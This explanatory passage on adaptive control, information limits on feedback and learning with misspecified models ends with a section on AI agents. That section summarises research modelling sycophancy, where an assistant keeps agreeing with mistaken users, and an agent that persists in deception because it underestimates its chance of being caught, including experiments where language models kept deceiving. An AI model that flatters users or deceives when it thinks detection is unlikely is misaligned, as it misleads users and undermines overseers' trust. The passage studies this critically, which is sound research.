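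*Adaptive robust predictive control with sample-based persistent excitation* (2022) compared controllers with and without enforced excitation on a simulated plant with three unknown parameters. The natural disturbances did not vary in enough ways to identify all three. Across 30 disturbance sequences, the controller with enforced excitation narrowed its range of possible parameters towards the true values. The others learned only during two brief transients, around steps 200 and 400.

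Excitation at the wrong frequency can also do harm. In Rohrs and colleagues' first run, the sine wave that destabilised the loop met the usual definition of sufficient excitation. They conclude that the input needs enough low-frequency variation to outweigh the destabilising effects, and they call this a delicate trade-off.

The corrections to the update rule have other drawbacks. A dead zone stops updates when the prediction error is no larger than the expected disturbance. This keeps small disturbances from changing the parameters, but the model also isn't updated for real changes until they cause larger errors. In the tank, a 1 cm dead zone would leave the model uncorrected as long as its predictions were off by less than 1 cm.

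Leakage pulls each estimate slightly back towards a default value at every step. If the pull is 1% of the distance, a steady push of 0.001 per step can move the estimate by at most 0.1, whereas without leakage the same push could move it any distance. With η = 0.2, the same pull leaves the estimate permanently short of the truth by about 5% of the distance from the default to the truth. During calm periods the data barely counteract the pull, so the estimate returns to the default, and if the loop is unstable at that value, leakage itself causes bursts.

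Projection moves any estimate that leaves a permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. A limit of q = 10 would have kept the slow drift well below the unstable region. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, prove that projection keeps the whole loop bounded, whatever the reference input, for a class of plants that includes the one Rohrs and colleagues used. But the designer has to know a suitable range in advance, and an estimate can stay at the edge of that range, far from the true value.

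For plants that change, designers often add a forgetting factor to least squares, which gives older data less weight. Bartos, Köhler and colleagues (2025) note in *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters* that ordinary recursive least squares cannot follow continuous change because it never forgets, but that a forgetting factor has to suit the speed of the change. Forgetting also causes a problem in calm periods. If each step multiplies the weight of old data by 0.99, only 0.7% of that weight remains after 500 steps. If those steps carried no information about some parameter, the estimator becomes about 150 times more sensitive to the next data that seem to carry some, even if they are only noise.

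In his commentary, Åström also suggests monitoring the excitation and switching adaptation off when it is too low: "don't fit a model to bad data". Poor data then can't make the model drift, but the model also can't follow changes in the plant while adaptation is off.

### Actions that both steer and inform

In dual control, the controller chooses each action both for its immediate effect and for what it will reveal about the system. Random signals and fixed thresholds don't depend on how much the controller needs to know.

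Suppose a shower is 10 degrees too cold. Turning its unlabelled tap one way warms the water and turning it the other way cools it, and each direction is equally likely to be the warmer one. A controller that minimises the expected squared error of the next step leaves the tap alone, because any turn would raise that expected error. It therefore never learns the direction, and the squared error stays at 100. Turning the tap enough to change the temperature by one degree raises the expected squared error to 101, the average of 9² and 11². If there is no noise, the temperature change shows which direction is warmer, and the controller can remove the whole error at the next step.

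When the temperature fluctuates randomly, the controller also has to decide how far to turn the tap. If the standard deviation is one degree, a one-degree test indicates the wrong direction about 16% of the time. A three-degree test is wrong only about 0.1% of the time, but adds 9 to the expected squared error instead of 1. The larger test is worthwhile for a long shower but may not be if the user is about to get out.

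An exact dual controller must plan for every belief it could reach through future observations. The number of cases grows so quickly that exact solutions are practical only for small problems. Most designs instead use certainty equivalence and gather information in some simpler way. Bartos and colleagues report that some methods for learning the linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared states and inputs, add exploratory noise to their commands. These methods also need an initial controller known to be stable.

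Some plants can be identified without deliberate tests. In *A Framework for Adaptive Stabilisation of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Siriya, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume that suitable controllers can hold the plant within an informative region, where the data identify its parameters. Their stability bounds then hold with some probability, and with high probability if every state is informative and the controllers can stabilise the plant from any state.

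### What is proved for plants that keep changing

A controller can fail when the plant changes fast, even if it would be stable were the plant to stop changing at any moment. Suppose a plant has two state variables. On odd steps, the new first variable is twice the old second variable, and the second becomes zero. On even steps, the variables swap roles. Either rule alone would bring both variables to zero within two steps. But when the rules alternate, each step moves the non-zero value to the other variable and doubles it.

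A plant that would be stable if it stopped changing at any moment is also stable while it changes, provided it changes slowly enough. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) states a version of this 1986 result. It assumes that if the plant stopped changing at any moment, its state after i more steps would be at most γλ<sup>i</sup> times its present size, with λ below 1. It also assumes that the total change in the dynamics over any n steps is at most a constant multiple of √n. The total change may grow without limit, but the average change per step has to shrink over longer periods. The result also allows a separate error in the dynamics that never dies out, provided that its long-run average is below (1 − λ)/γ, which is 0.25 when γ = 2 and λ = 0.5.

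Bartos and colleagues prove a bound for a controller that must also estimate the changing plant. The plant is linear, and its parameters θ vary within a known set. At each step, the controller updates its estimate of θ by least mean squares (the gradient method from the section on drift) and projects the estimate onto the set. It then applies the linear quadratic regulator that would be best if θ equalled the estimate and never changed.

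The proof follows the squared distance between the estimate and the true parameters. An update with step size η reduces this quantity by at least η times the squared prediction error, apart from the effect of disturbances. A parameter movement of size Δ can raise it by at most 2DΔ, where D is the width of the set. Since the squared distance can't fall below zero, the reductions can't exceed the increases by more than its starting value. With no disturbances, the long-run average squared prediction error is therefore at most

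2DΔ/η

where Δ is now the average movement per step. With D = 1, η = 0.1 and Δ = 0.001, the typical prediction error is at most 0.14. If the plant moves a hundred times faster, the bound on the typical error is ten times larger. In the snowfall example the lag grew in direct proportion to the speed, because every observation revealed the whole gap. Here the bound also covers data that reveal only part of the parameter error, so it does not require persistent excitation.

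Combining this with the controller, Bartos and colleagues bound the total squared state by a weighted sum of the initial errors, the squared disturbances and the total movement of the parameters. The theorem assumes that the step size and the width of the parameter set are small enough. They also tested the method in simulations of a four-rotor drone moving in a vertical plane.

The bound holds for any path the parameters take within the set, including one caused by the controller's own actions. If there are no disturbances and the plant moves by at most k times the size of the state at each step, the typical state is eventually no larger than Ck, where C is the weight on parameter movement. Feedback from the controller's errors can't then cause runaway growth, but only because the theorem assumes the plant never leaves a small known set. The queue that grew without limit would break this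 assumption.

A controller can also estimate how fast the plant is changing. *Delay-Enabled Adaptive Learning of Time-Varying Parameters* (2026) adds one extra variable that uses a delay to estimate each parameter's rate of change. The error then depends on how fast that rate changes, as it did when the snowfall app estimated the drift's speed.

Many older guarantees hold only as time goes to infinity, so they offer little assurance about the near term. Non-asymptotic results give an error bound that holds with high probability after a finite number of steps. *Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints* (2026) uses such bounds for unknown linear plants with limited inputs and unbounded noise. It treats the model's error as a disturbance that fades as data accumulate, and derives stability bounds for a controller that learns as it operates. If the plant keeps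 drifting, the model's error need not fade, so the argument does not directly apply.

Limits on the controller's strength make lag more dangerous. *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (Kohler, 2026) studies nonlinear plants with changing parameters and limited inputs. The total squared distance between output and target grows at most linearly with the energy of the noise and disturbances and with the total movement of the parameters. This bound holds even with large initial uncertainty if the plant is stable without control, but an unstable plant has to start within a certain region and the uncertainty has to be small.

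A simple unstable plant shows why the guarantee is weaker. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation by 1.5 and the controller can add or subtract at most 1. From a deviation of 1.9, full effort reduces it to 1.85, and further effort brings it to zero. From 2.1, full effort leaves 2.15, and the deviation keeps growing whatever the controller does. If a deviation starts at 0.5 and a faulty model leads the controller to do nothing, it reaches 0.75, 1.13, 1.69 and then 2.53. The model has to improve within three steps, because after the fourth the controller can't recover the plant even with a perfect model.

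## How much information and feedback tracking requires

A better algorithm would have prevented many of the failures described so far, but some limits apply to every algorithm. If errors grow faster than information arrives to correct them, no controller can keep up. And if the law governing the system is too uncertain, the system can get out of control before any controller has learned enough about it.

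### How fast information has to arrive

Suppose a sensor watches a quantity x that changes as follows:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t)

Here u is the controller's action and a, which the controller knows, is a growth factor greater than 1. The sensor measures x exactly but can send the controller only R bits per step, so each message picks out one of 2<sup>R</sup> possibilities.

At first, the controller knows only that x lies in an interval of width W. One step later, two values that were one unit apart are a units apart, so the interval has width aW. The action shifts the whole interval but doesn't change its width. The sensor then divides the interval into 2<sup>R</sup> equal parts and reports which part contains x, leaving a width of

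aW/2<sup>R</sup>

If a is 2 and each message has one bit, the interval doubles at every step and the message halves it again, so the controller never becomes more certain. With two bits, the message cuts the doubled interval to a quarter, so it ends each step half as long as it began. In general, the interval shrinks if R, the number of bits per message, is greater than log<sub>2</sub> a.

No other code does better in the worst case. Over t steps, the sensor can send at most 2<sup>Rt</sup> different sequences of messages. Starting values that lead to the same sequence also lead to the same actions. Grouped by sequence, the starting values cover the whole interval, so at least one group must span W/2<sup>Rt</sup> or more. After t steps, its members are a<sup>t</sup> times as far apart, so they span at least W(a/2<sup>R</sup>)<sup>t</sup>. If R is below log<sub>2</sub> a, this width grows without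 limit, and no single series of actions can keep all the members near the target.

Disturbances make the requirement slightly stricter. If they widen the interval by one unit per step, its width settles at 1/(1 − a/2<sup>R</sup>). For a = 2, the width settles at two units with two bits per step, but with exactly one bit it grows by one unit every step.

The data-rate theorem extends this argument to linear systems with many variables. Engineers find the combinations of variables that each grow or shrink by their own factor. The required rate is the sum of log<sub>2</sub> of every factor whose size is greater than 1. Tatikonda and Mitter (2004), in *Control Over Noisy Channels*, state that a noiseless link with any rate above this sum can stabilise the system, and that no link with a lower rate can. A system with factors of 2, 1.2 and 0.3 needs 1 + 0.26 = 1.26 bits per step. The third factor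 adds nothing because errors in that combination shrink by themselves.

Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, found that the same rate is the threshold for keeping the average squared state bounded in systems with random noise, even when the noise has no upper limit. For nonlinear systems, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports that the sum still gives the rate needed to stabilise a system at an equilibrium, using the growth factors near that point, but that stabilising it from any starting state is a fundamentally different problem.

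### Late and lost messages

A fixed delay doesn't change the required rate, because the link still carries R bits per step in the long run. But the error keeps growing while a message is in transit. At a = 2, a five-step delay makes the remaining uncertainty at least 32 times as large.

Lost messages raise the required rate. Tatikonda and Mitter consider a link that loses a share α of its messages, where the sensor learns which ones arrived. Without disturbances, the estimation error shrinks to zero if each message carries R bits and (1 − α)R is greater than log<sub>2</sub> a. If 30% of messages are lost and a is 2, each message needs more than 1.43 bits.

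With continuing disturbances, the average squared error in this example is infinite even if every message that arrives is perfect. The chance of losing ten particular messages in a row is about six in a million, but such a run multiplies the squared error by about a million, so it contributes about 6 to the average. Each additional loss multiplies this contribution by 1.2, so the sum over longer and longer runs is infinite. The error is still usually small. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that this pattern is common. If a memoryless link can't deliver any information with complete certainty, the chance of a large deviation in an unstable system falls no faster than a power of the deviation's size. As with the bursting controllers, a long period of small errors is little guide to how large later errors will be.

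### The rate needed for a given accuracy

A bounded error may still be too large to act on. To find the rate needed for a particular accuracy, suppose the world state follows

x(t+1) = a x(t) + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². Suppose also that the model must have a mean squared error of D after each message. By the next step, the old error has grown to a²D and the noise has added σ². The next message must therefore reduce the variance from a²D + σ² to D. Information theory gives the minimum cost of reducing a Gaussian variance from V to D as ½ log<sub>2</sub>(V/D) bits, so the minimum tracking rate is

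½ log<sub>2</sub>(a² + σ²/D)

If this is negative, the model needs no messages. With a = 0.5 and σ² = 1, for example, x stays close to zero, and a constant estimate of zero has a long-run squared error of 1.33.

Tatikonda, Sahai and Mitter (1999), in *Control of LQG Systems Under Communication Constraints*, give the same relation as a formula for the smallest error at a given rate:

D = σ²/(2<sup>2R</sup> − a²)

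It applies only if R is greater than log<sub>2</sub> a. At or below that rate, the error cannot be kept below any finite limit. The table uses σ² = 1.

| Bits per step | Smallest squared error, a = 1 | Smallest squared error, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.33 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 0.33 | 18 |
| 1.16 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1.73 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

When the growth factor a is 1, errors persist but don't grow, so any positive information rate gives a finite error. Reducing the squared error from 1 to 0.1 raises the required rate from 0.5 to 1.73 bits per step. When a is 2, keeping the squared error at 1 takes 1.16 bits per step, most of which is needed to stop the old error from doubling. At high accuracy, nearly all the uncertainty is fresh noise, so the growth factor hardly matters, and halving the typical error takes about one more bit per step.

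Practical codes come close to these rates. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (Kostina and Hassibi, 2016) analyses a simple scheme in which the sensor sends only a rounded version of the difference between the true state and the controller's prediction. In an example with a growth factor of 2, the scheme needed at most about 0.7 bits per step more than the paper's lower bound.

The scale of the rounding has to adapt, though, because a fixed number of bits at a fixed scale can cover only a limited range of errors. If the noise has no upper limit, an error eventually falls so far outside this range that the controller can't recover. Kostina and Hassibi describe codes that avoid this by "zooming out" to a coarser scale when the system is far from its target and zooming back in as it returns. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that, over a link with a finite number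 of bits, a strategy that changes over time can stabilise even a system whose growth factor is random and has no upper limit.

### How the optimiser's actions change the growth factor

If the model can predict what an action will do, the action adds nothing to the required rate, because it shifts the interval of possible values without widening it. In the lorry example, an app that had an accurate figure for the wear each lorry caused could add the extra minutes to its estimate without observing them. It would need observations only for the wear it couldn't predict.

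Feedback from errors does change the rate, because it changes the growth factor a. In the queue example, each minute of error added k minutes to the trip by the next step, so an uncorrected error grows by a factor of a = 1 + k at each step. If k is 0.11, the model needs log<sub>2</sub> 1.11, or about 0.15 bits per step. If k is −0.05, errors shrink and stay bounded without any observations.

The app with k = 0.11 and η = 0.1 lost track of the road even though it observed the travel time exactly at every step. Its data carried far more than 0.15 bits, but its update rule corrected too little of the error. A better rule would have tracked the road with the same data, but no rule could have done so if the data rate had been below the limit.

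A faster optimiser can push a system towards that limit. If the app acts 20 times between observations and each action multiplies the error by 1.11, the error grows about eightfold. Each observation must then carry at least three bits. If the app acted only six times, one bit would be more than enough.

### When the law itself is unknown

The data-rate theorem assumes that the controller knows the law of motion. Xie and Guo (2000) asked the opposite question, which Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, explains in a survey. Their controller observes the state exactly, with no limit on bits, but doesn't know the function f in

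y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

The disturbance w is bounded. The function f may jump, but over long distances its slope can't exceed L. More precisely, for any slope slightly above L, f(x) and f(y) differ by at most that slope times the distance between x and y, plus some constant. Xie and Guo proved that a single controller can stabilise all such systems if L is below 3/2 + √2, about 2.91. If L is at or above this value, every controller fails to stabilise at least one of them. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) reports that later researchers call this number the Xie–Guo constant.

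The controller that achieves the limit estimates f at the current state from the nearest state it has visited before, and aims for the middle of the range it has visited so far. Suppose the state has just landed a distance d outside the old range, so that the range now has width W. The nearest earlier state is d away, so the estimate of f can be wrong by Ld. Leaving out disturbances and the extra constant, the next state can then land outside the range by at most

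Ld − W/2

Suppose the first miss is one unit from the starting point and every later estimate is as wrong as possible. With L = 2, the next three misses are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.4 units outside the range, and then the state lands back inside it. With L = 3, the next four misses are 2.5, 5.8, 12.6 and 26.9 units outside, and eventually each miss is about twice the one before.

The limit itself follows from the same formula. Each miss d also adds d to the range, so the misses satisfy

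d(n+1) = (L + ½) d(n) − L d(n−1)

They can keep growing only if z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0 has a real solution, which requires (L + ½)² ≥ 4L. For L above 1, this means L ≥ 3/2 + √2. The calculation shows why this controller succeeds or fails, and Xie and Guo proved that no other controller has a higher limit.

L measures only the uncertainty about f. If the controller has an approximate model of f, its actions can cancel the part that the model predicts, and the limit applies only to the remainder. The controller can therefore handle a steep f if its model of f is accurate.

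The limit is lower for systems with more variables. A system with many variables can keep moving in directions where the controller has no nearby experience. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, proves that there is a limit for each number of variables, d, and that it approaches 1 + (ln d)/(2d) as d grows. The limit is between 1.4 and 2.91 for two variables, below 1.141 for 100, and below 1.02 for 1,000. At or above the limit, every controller fails on some system even without disturbances. If L is below 1, the state stays bounded without any control. So with 1,000 variables and no other knowledge of the law, feedback extends the range of slopes guaranteed to be safe by less than 2%.

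Measuring more often gives a controller more chances to learn. Guo also describes a system whose state x changes continuously at a rate f(x) + u, where f is unknown and u is the controller's action. The size of f(x) is at most L times the size of x plus a constant. The controller measures x and sets a new action once every h units of time. It can stabilise every such system if Lh is below ln 4, about 1.39, but no controller can stabilise them all if Lh is above 7.53. If L is 0.5 per minute, for example, measuring every two and a half minutes is often enough, but measuring every 16 minutes is not. Guo leaves open whether it is possible for values of Lh between these limits.

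### Learning one number too late

A controller can fail even if it knows everything about the law except one number. Guo proved this in 1997 for the system

y(t+1) = θ f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

The number θ is fixed but unknown, w is Gaussian noise, and f is a known function that grows like y<sup>b</sup>. If b is below 4, a controller can stabilise the system by estimating θ by least squares and acting as if the estimate were exact. If b is 4 or more, the output has a positive probability of growing faster than exponentially under any controller.

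A rough calculation explains the number 4. When noise is about one unit, an observation at output y gives an estimate of θ with an error of about 1/y<sup>b</sup>. The controller uses this estimate at the next output, where the error is multiplied by the new value of y<sup>b</sup>. Each output is therefore about the ratio of the previous output to the one before it, raised to the power b. Suppose two successive outputs are 10 and 100. With b = 3, the next three are about 1,000, 1,000 and 1, so the controller recovers. With b = 4, they grow to about 10<sup>4</sup>, 10<sup>8</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup>.

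The controller's estimate of θ improves at every step of this explosion, and Guo notes that it converges to the true value. The system still fails completely at its objective. Without noise, a single informative observation would reveal θ exactly, and the system would be easy to control at any b.

The system is harder to stabilise when the law has more unknown numbers. Guo reports that if the law is a sum of powers of y, each with its own unknown multiplier, and the highest power is any number above 1, the system is in general impossible to stabilise once there are enough multipliers.

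These thresholds are worst-case results. They show that some functions, or some runs of bad luck, defeat any controller, but not that a typical system will. Many real systems also stop growing at some point, as the queue did.

### Laws that switch at random

A changing law can be impossible to follow even for a controller that knows all its possible forms. Guo's survey includes a system that multiplies its state by either A<sub>1</sub> or A<sub>2</sub> at each step, before adding the action and some noise. With probability p, the system switches to the other factor at the next step. The controller can't observe the factor directly. It can stabilise the system only if

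(A<sub>2</sub> − A<sub>1</sub>)² p(1 − p) < 1

When the state is large, the controller can work out the latest factor from its effect, but it has to choose its next action before seeing the next factor, so it can at best cancel the expected factor. The left-hand side of the inequality is the variance that remains, and each step multiplies the squared state by this variance.

If the factors differ by 3, the system is controllable when p is below about 0.13. It is also controllable when p is above 0.87, because a factor that switches nearly every time is easy to predict. Between these values, the controller fails however precisely it measures the state. So frequent change doesn't make a world untrackable if the changes follow a pattern that the model can learn.

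### Enough different actions

A controller with all the information it needs may still lack a suitable action. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, formulated this in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. "Variety" means the number of states something can be in, or the base-2 logarithm of that number. Suppose a controller faces n possible disturbances and has r possible actions, and under any one action, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. There will then be at least n/r different outcomes, however the controller matches actions to disturbances. With eight disturbances and two actions, there are at least four outcomes, and the controller needs at least eight actions to guarantee the same outcome every time.

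The data-rate theorem concerns how much information reaches the controller, and Ashby's law adds a limit on what the controller can do with it. In the earlier example of an unstable plant, a controller that could add or subtract at most 1 lost control once the deviation passed 2, even with a perfect model.

Tatikonda and colleagues derive a related limit in which both requirements can be measured in bits. They treat the plant as a noisy link that carries the controller's actions. Stabilising a system with growth factor a and noise variance σ² requires an average squared action of at least (a² − 1)σ². At a = 2, the typical action must be at least 1.7 times as large as the typical noise. The formula for the capacity of a noisy link converts this minimum to log<sub>2</sub> a bits per step, the same threshold as for the sensor's messages.

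### Why a complex world can need few bits

A world with many variables doesn't necessarily need a high data rate, because the data-rate theorem counts only the variables whose errors grow. Even a thousand variables need no information to stay bounded if their errors die out. A variable whose error doubles each step needs one bit per step. Small instabilities add up, so a hundred independent variables whose errors each grow by 5% per step need about seven bits per step in total.

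The objective can reduce the requirement further. Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, consider a general system, linear or not, whose controller has to keep an average cost below a target. They define F as the smallest amount of information about the state, per step, that the actions have to contain to meet the target. Over a long period, the necessary communication rate is at least F and at most about

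F + log<sub>2</sub>(F + 3.4) + 2

If F is 100 bits, the rate is between 100 and about 109. If F is 1 bit, the upper limit is about 5, so the result is less informative about systems that need little information.

Variables that don't affect which actions meet the target add nothing to F. Suppose the navigation app sends all its drivers by either the highway or the back road. Its decision contains at most one bit, even if thousands of weather readings, roadworks and school timetables affect the travel times. An observer who knew all of these could work out the better road and send the app that one bit.

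But the observer still has to know which road is better. Atay and colleagues assume that the sensor sees the full state and that the designers know the system's laws, so F measures only the information that has to pass from the sensor to the controller. A model that has to discover which variables matter needs more data. It also can't judge a variable's relevance only by its effect on today's performance. Atay and colleagues calculate F over the whole period, so a variable that affects only later performance still counts. For example, damage to the shared bridge would count if the repairs took an unpredictable number of days.

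## Models that cannot represent the world they act on

A model can receive all the information it needs and still be wrong if none of its possible settings matches the world. If the world stopped changing, the lag would disappear, and if the model also had unlimited data, so would the noise. The error that remained would be approximation error. An optimiser can raise or lower this error by choosing where to act.

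### A straight line on a curve

Suppose the true relationship is f(x) = x² and the model can represent only straight lines. At the current x, the model matches the height and slope of the curve exactly. If the optimiser then moves h units before the model refits, the error is

(x + h)² − (x² + 2xh) = h²

Moving 1 unit gives an error of 1, and moving 3 units gives an error of 9, even though the curve has not changed and the observations contain no noise. Refitting after every unit would keep the error at 1 or less over the whole journey, so frequent updating can partly make up for a model that is too simple. Fitting one line to the whole range can't do this, however much data it uses. The best single line for x between −3 and 3 is wrong by 4.5 in places, compared with 0.5 for x between −1 and 1.

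Optimisers also tend to move towards points where the model's predictions are too favourable. Suppose a shop's profit at price x is 10x − x². At a price of 2, the profit is 16 and rises by 6 per unit of price. A straight line through that point with the same slope predicts a profit of 64 at a price of 10, where the real profit is zero. The best price is 5, but a rising line has no peak, so an optimiser that uses it will raise the price as far as its limits allow.

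### Beliefs that fit only the data behaviour produces

A model is misspecified if none of its settings reproduces how the world behaves. As data accumulate, a Bayesian learner with such a model comes to believe the setting that fits best. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures fit by how much worse the setting predicts the data than a true model would. If the learner also acts, its actions affect which data it sees, and therefore which setting fits best.

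Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the state in which such a learner can come to rest. Let p(x) be the share of the time that the learner takes action x, and let D(x, θ) be the divergence between the true outcomes of x and those that setting θ predicts. A Berk–Nash equilibrium meets two conditions:

1. Every action the learner takes is optimal given its beliefs.
2. Its beliefs include only settings θ that minimise Σ p(x) D(x, θ).

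An action the learner never takes has p(x) = 0, so the data do not directly test beliefs about it. Esponda and Pouzo prove that their framework always has at least one equilibrium, and that if behaviour settles down, it settles at an equilibrium.

In their example, a seller can charge 2 or 10. On average the seller sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, which fits the demand curve 42 − 4x, where x is the price. But the seller considers only curves a − bx with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The table shows what the seller comes to believe under three pricing habits.

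| Pricing habit | Best-fitting curve | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 40 − 3x | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | 37 − 3.5x (one of several) | 60 | 20 |
| 10 once in 36 sales periods | 40 − 3.33x | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Each price produces data that favour the other, so neither habit in the first two rows can last. The last row is the only equilibrium. There the seller thinks both prices earn the same, although the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The seller's forecast of average revenue, 66.7, is exactly right, but the sales estimates for both prices are wrong, and an auditor who checked only average revenue would miss those errors.

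### Prices that never settle

*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) gave an early example of a seller who learns about demand through a wrong model and whose price never settles. As in the table, a long run of low prices makes the high price look attractive, and after enough high prices the low one looks better again.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that in some of Nyarko's examples the share of time spent on each action converges, even though the actions keep changing. Their simplest case amounts to a choice between two bets on a coin. The first bet pays if the coin lands tails, and the second pays if it lands heads. The coin lands heads 75% of the time after the first bet and 25% after the second, but the player's model assumes that the bet doesn't affect the coin.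 In the long run the player makes each bet half the time and sees heads half the time, so the model puts the chance of winning at 50%. The real chance is 25% with either bet. More data can't correct this error, because the model has no parameter for the effect of the player's choice.

With three actions, even the shares may never converge. In another of their examples, each action pulls the outcome towards a different point, and the player again attributes the result to the world. The shares then cycle almost surely. The player learns from the whole record, so changing the average takes more new data as the record grows. Each run of one action therefore lasts longer than the last, and an observer could easily mistake a late run for convergence.

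Beliefs can converge under other wrong models. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove this for cases where states and actions vary continuously and a single number summarises the learner's beliefs. Their earlier work shows that convergence isn't always desirable.

### Learning that makes performance worse

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies people who overestimate their own ability and do not revise that estimate. An overconfident team member, disappointed by the team's results, concludes that the others are less able than they seemed and takes over more of their work. This lowers the results further, which seems to confirm the conclusion.

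A simplified version of one of their models shows how far this can go. A policymaker's results depend on her ability a, the state of the economy φ and the match between that state and her policy e:

result = a + φ − c|e − φ| + noise

The best policy is e = φ. Her ability a and the state φ are both actually zero, but she is certain that a = 1. Suppose c is 0.8 and she starts with the right policy, e = 0. She expects an average result of 1 and gets 0. Since she won't doubt her ability, she blames the economy and infers that φ = −0.56, the state that would explain a result of 0.

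If her policy were fixed, the mistake would not grow or harm her results. But she changes the policy to −0.56, which lowers the real result to −0.44, although she expected 0.44. If she waits for enough data before each change, her next beliefs are −1.05 and −1.49, and they approach −5, where she expects a result of −4 and gets it.

| Cost of a mismatch, c | Final belief if policy is fixed at 0 | Final belief if she adjusts it | Final result |
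|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −2 | −1 |
| 0.8 | −0.56 | −5 | −4 |
| 0.9 | −0.53 | −10 | −9 |

The correct policy would give a result of 0 in every row. Heidhues and colleagues prove both patterns for a broader class of problems. Freedom to adjust the action makes the final belief worse when the action starts close enough to the best one, and so does a larger loss from getting the action wrong. Their proof assumes that the best action depends on ability and on the outside state in opposite ways, or hardly depends on ability at all.

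Underconfidence does much less damage. If the policymaker believed her ability was −1, good results would make her too optimistic about the economy, but the losses from her mistaken policy would then reduce that optimism. With c = 0.8, she would end at φ = 0.56 and lose only 0.44.

Faster updating doesn't help the overconfident policymaker, who would only reach −5 sooner. Her forecast errors don't reveal her mistake either. Heidhues and colleagues show that in the long run these errors have the same distribution as the real noise, so her model passes a standard statistical test. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment that found the predicted pattern in overconfident participants, who repeatedly chose poor actions, misread the results and formed increasingly mistaken beliefs.

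A wrong belief can also be harmless. If results depend only on the team's total ability and the member's effort, overrating oneself and underrating the others cancel out. The member gets the total right and chooses the right effort.

### Applying the theory to AI agents

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain sycophancy, in which AI systems trained on human approval keep agreeing with users who are wrong. In the paper's setup, an assistant can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Raters approve of agreement with probability p<sub>A</sub> and of correction with probability p<sub>C</sub>. The assistant's own model has only one parameter, θ, and puts the chance of approval at θ for agreeing and 1 − θ for correcting. It therefore can't represent a world where raters usually approve of both.

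If the assistant agrees a share q of the time, the best-fitting value is

θ = q p<sub>A</sub> + (1 − q)(1 − p<sub>C</sub>)

and the assistant prefers agreeing whenever θ is above 0.5. Suppose raters approve of 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections. An assistant that always agrees sees 60% approval and infers that corrections would get only 40%, so it continues. One that always corrects sees 80%, infers 20% for agreement, and also continues. The dividing line is at q = 0.75.

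| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Corrects |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Corrects or agrees, depending on its history |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Keeps switching |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Agrees |

An assistant with correct beliefs would correct the user in the first three rows, because correction earns more approval. With the one-parameter model, the theorem guarantees correction only if p<sub>C</sub> is above 0.5 and p<sub>A</sub> is below 0.5. Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to fluent falsehoods, replacing agreement with confident style.

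Their second model concerns deception. An agent gets a payoff of 10 for being honest. If it deceives, it gets 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it, so deception has the higher expected payoff only if the chance of being caught is below 0.45. The agent's model allows only a limited range of values for that chance. If the range is 0 to 0.1 and the true chance is 0.9, the agent settles on 0.1, expects a payoff of 80 and gets −80 on average. It keeps deceiving because it can't represent a risk high enough to deter it. If the whole range lies above 0.45, the agent is always honest. If the range includes values on both sides of 0.45, the agent can stay honest, but only while it believes the chance of being caught is high enough to deter it, and it doesn't test that belief while it is honest.

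Checking forecasts against outcomes would expose only one of the two traps. The deceptive agent expects to fail at most 10% of the time but fails 90% of the time. The assistant that always agrees correctly predicts its 60% approval, so its record contains no error to investigate.

The proofs depend on the strong assumptions that approval rates and risks never change, that the learner moves towards the best-fitting setting as a Bayesian would, and that it then picks the action this setting favours. The most important assumption is that the assistant's model ties approval for agreement to disapproval of correction. Xu and colleagues assume this tie as a simple representative case and do not find it inside any language model.

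The experiment tested the predictions on models from six families, including GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each model chose repeatedly between agreeing and correcting, and its prompt listed its ten most recent choices and rewards. The tests covered a 10 × 10 grid of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point. Models reliably corrected users when only correction earned frequent rewards. Models varied widely when both rewards were frequent, and switched most often when both were rare.

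This fits the theory, but it also fits a much simpler rule of repeating an action after a reward and changing it after a failure. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiment shows how models use a short history, not how training changes them. The deception test is weaker evidence still. System prompts limited what each model was to believe about the risk of being caught, so the models could have produced the result just by following their prompts. Models with the optimistic prompt kept deceiving at nearly every step even as the real risk approached 100%.

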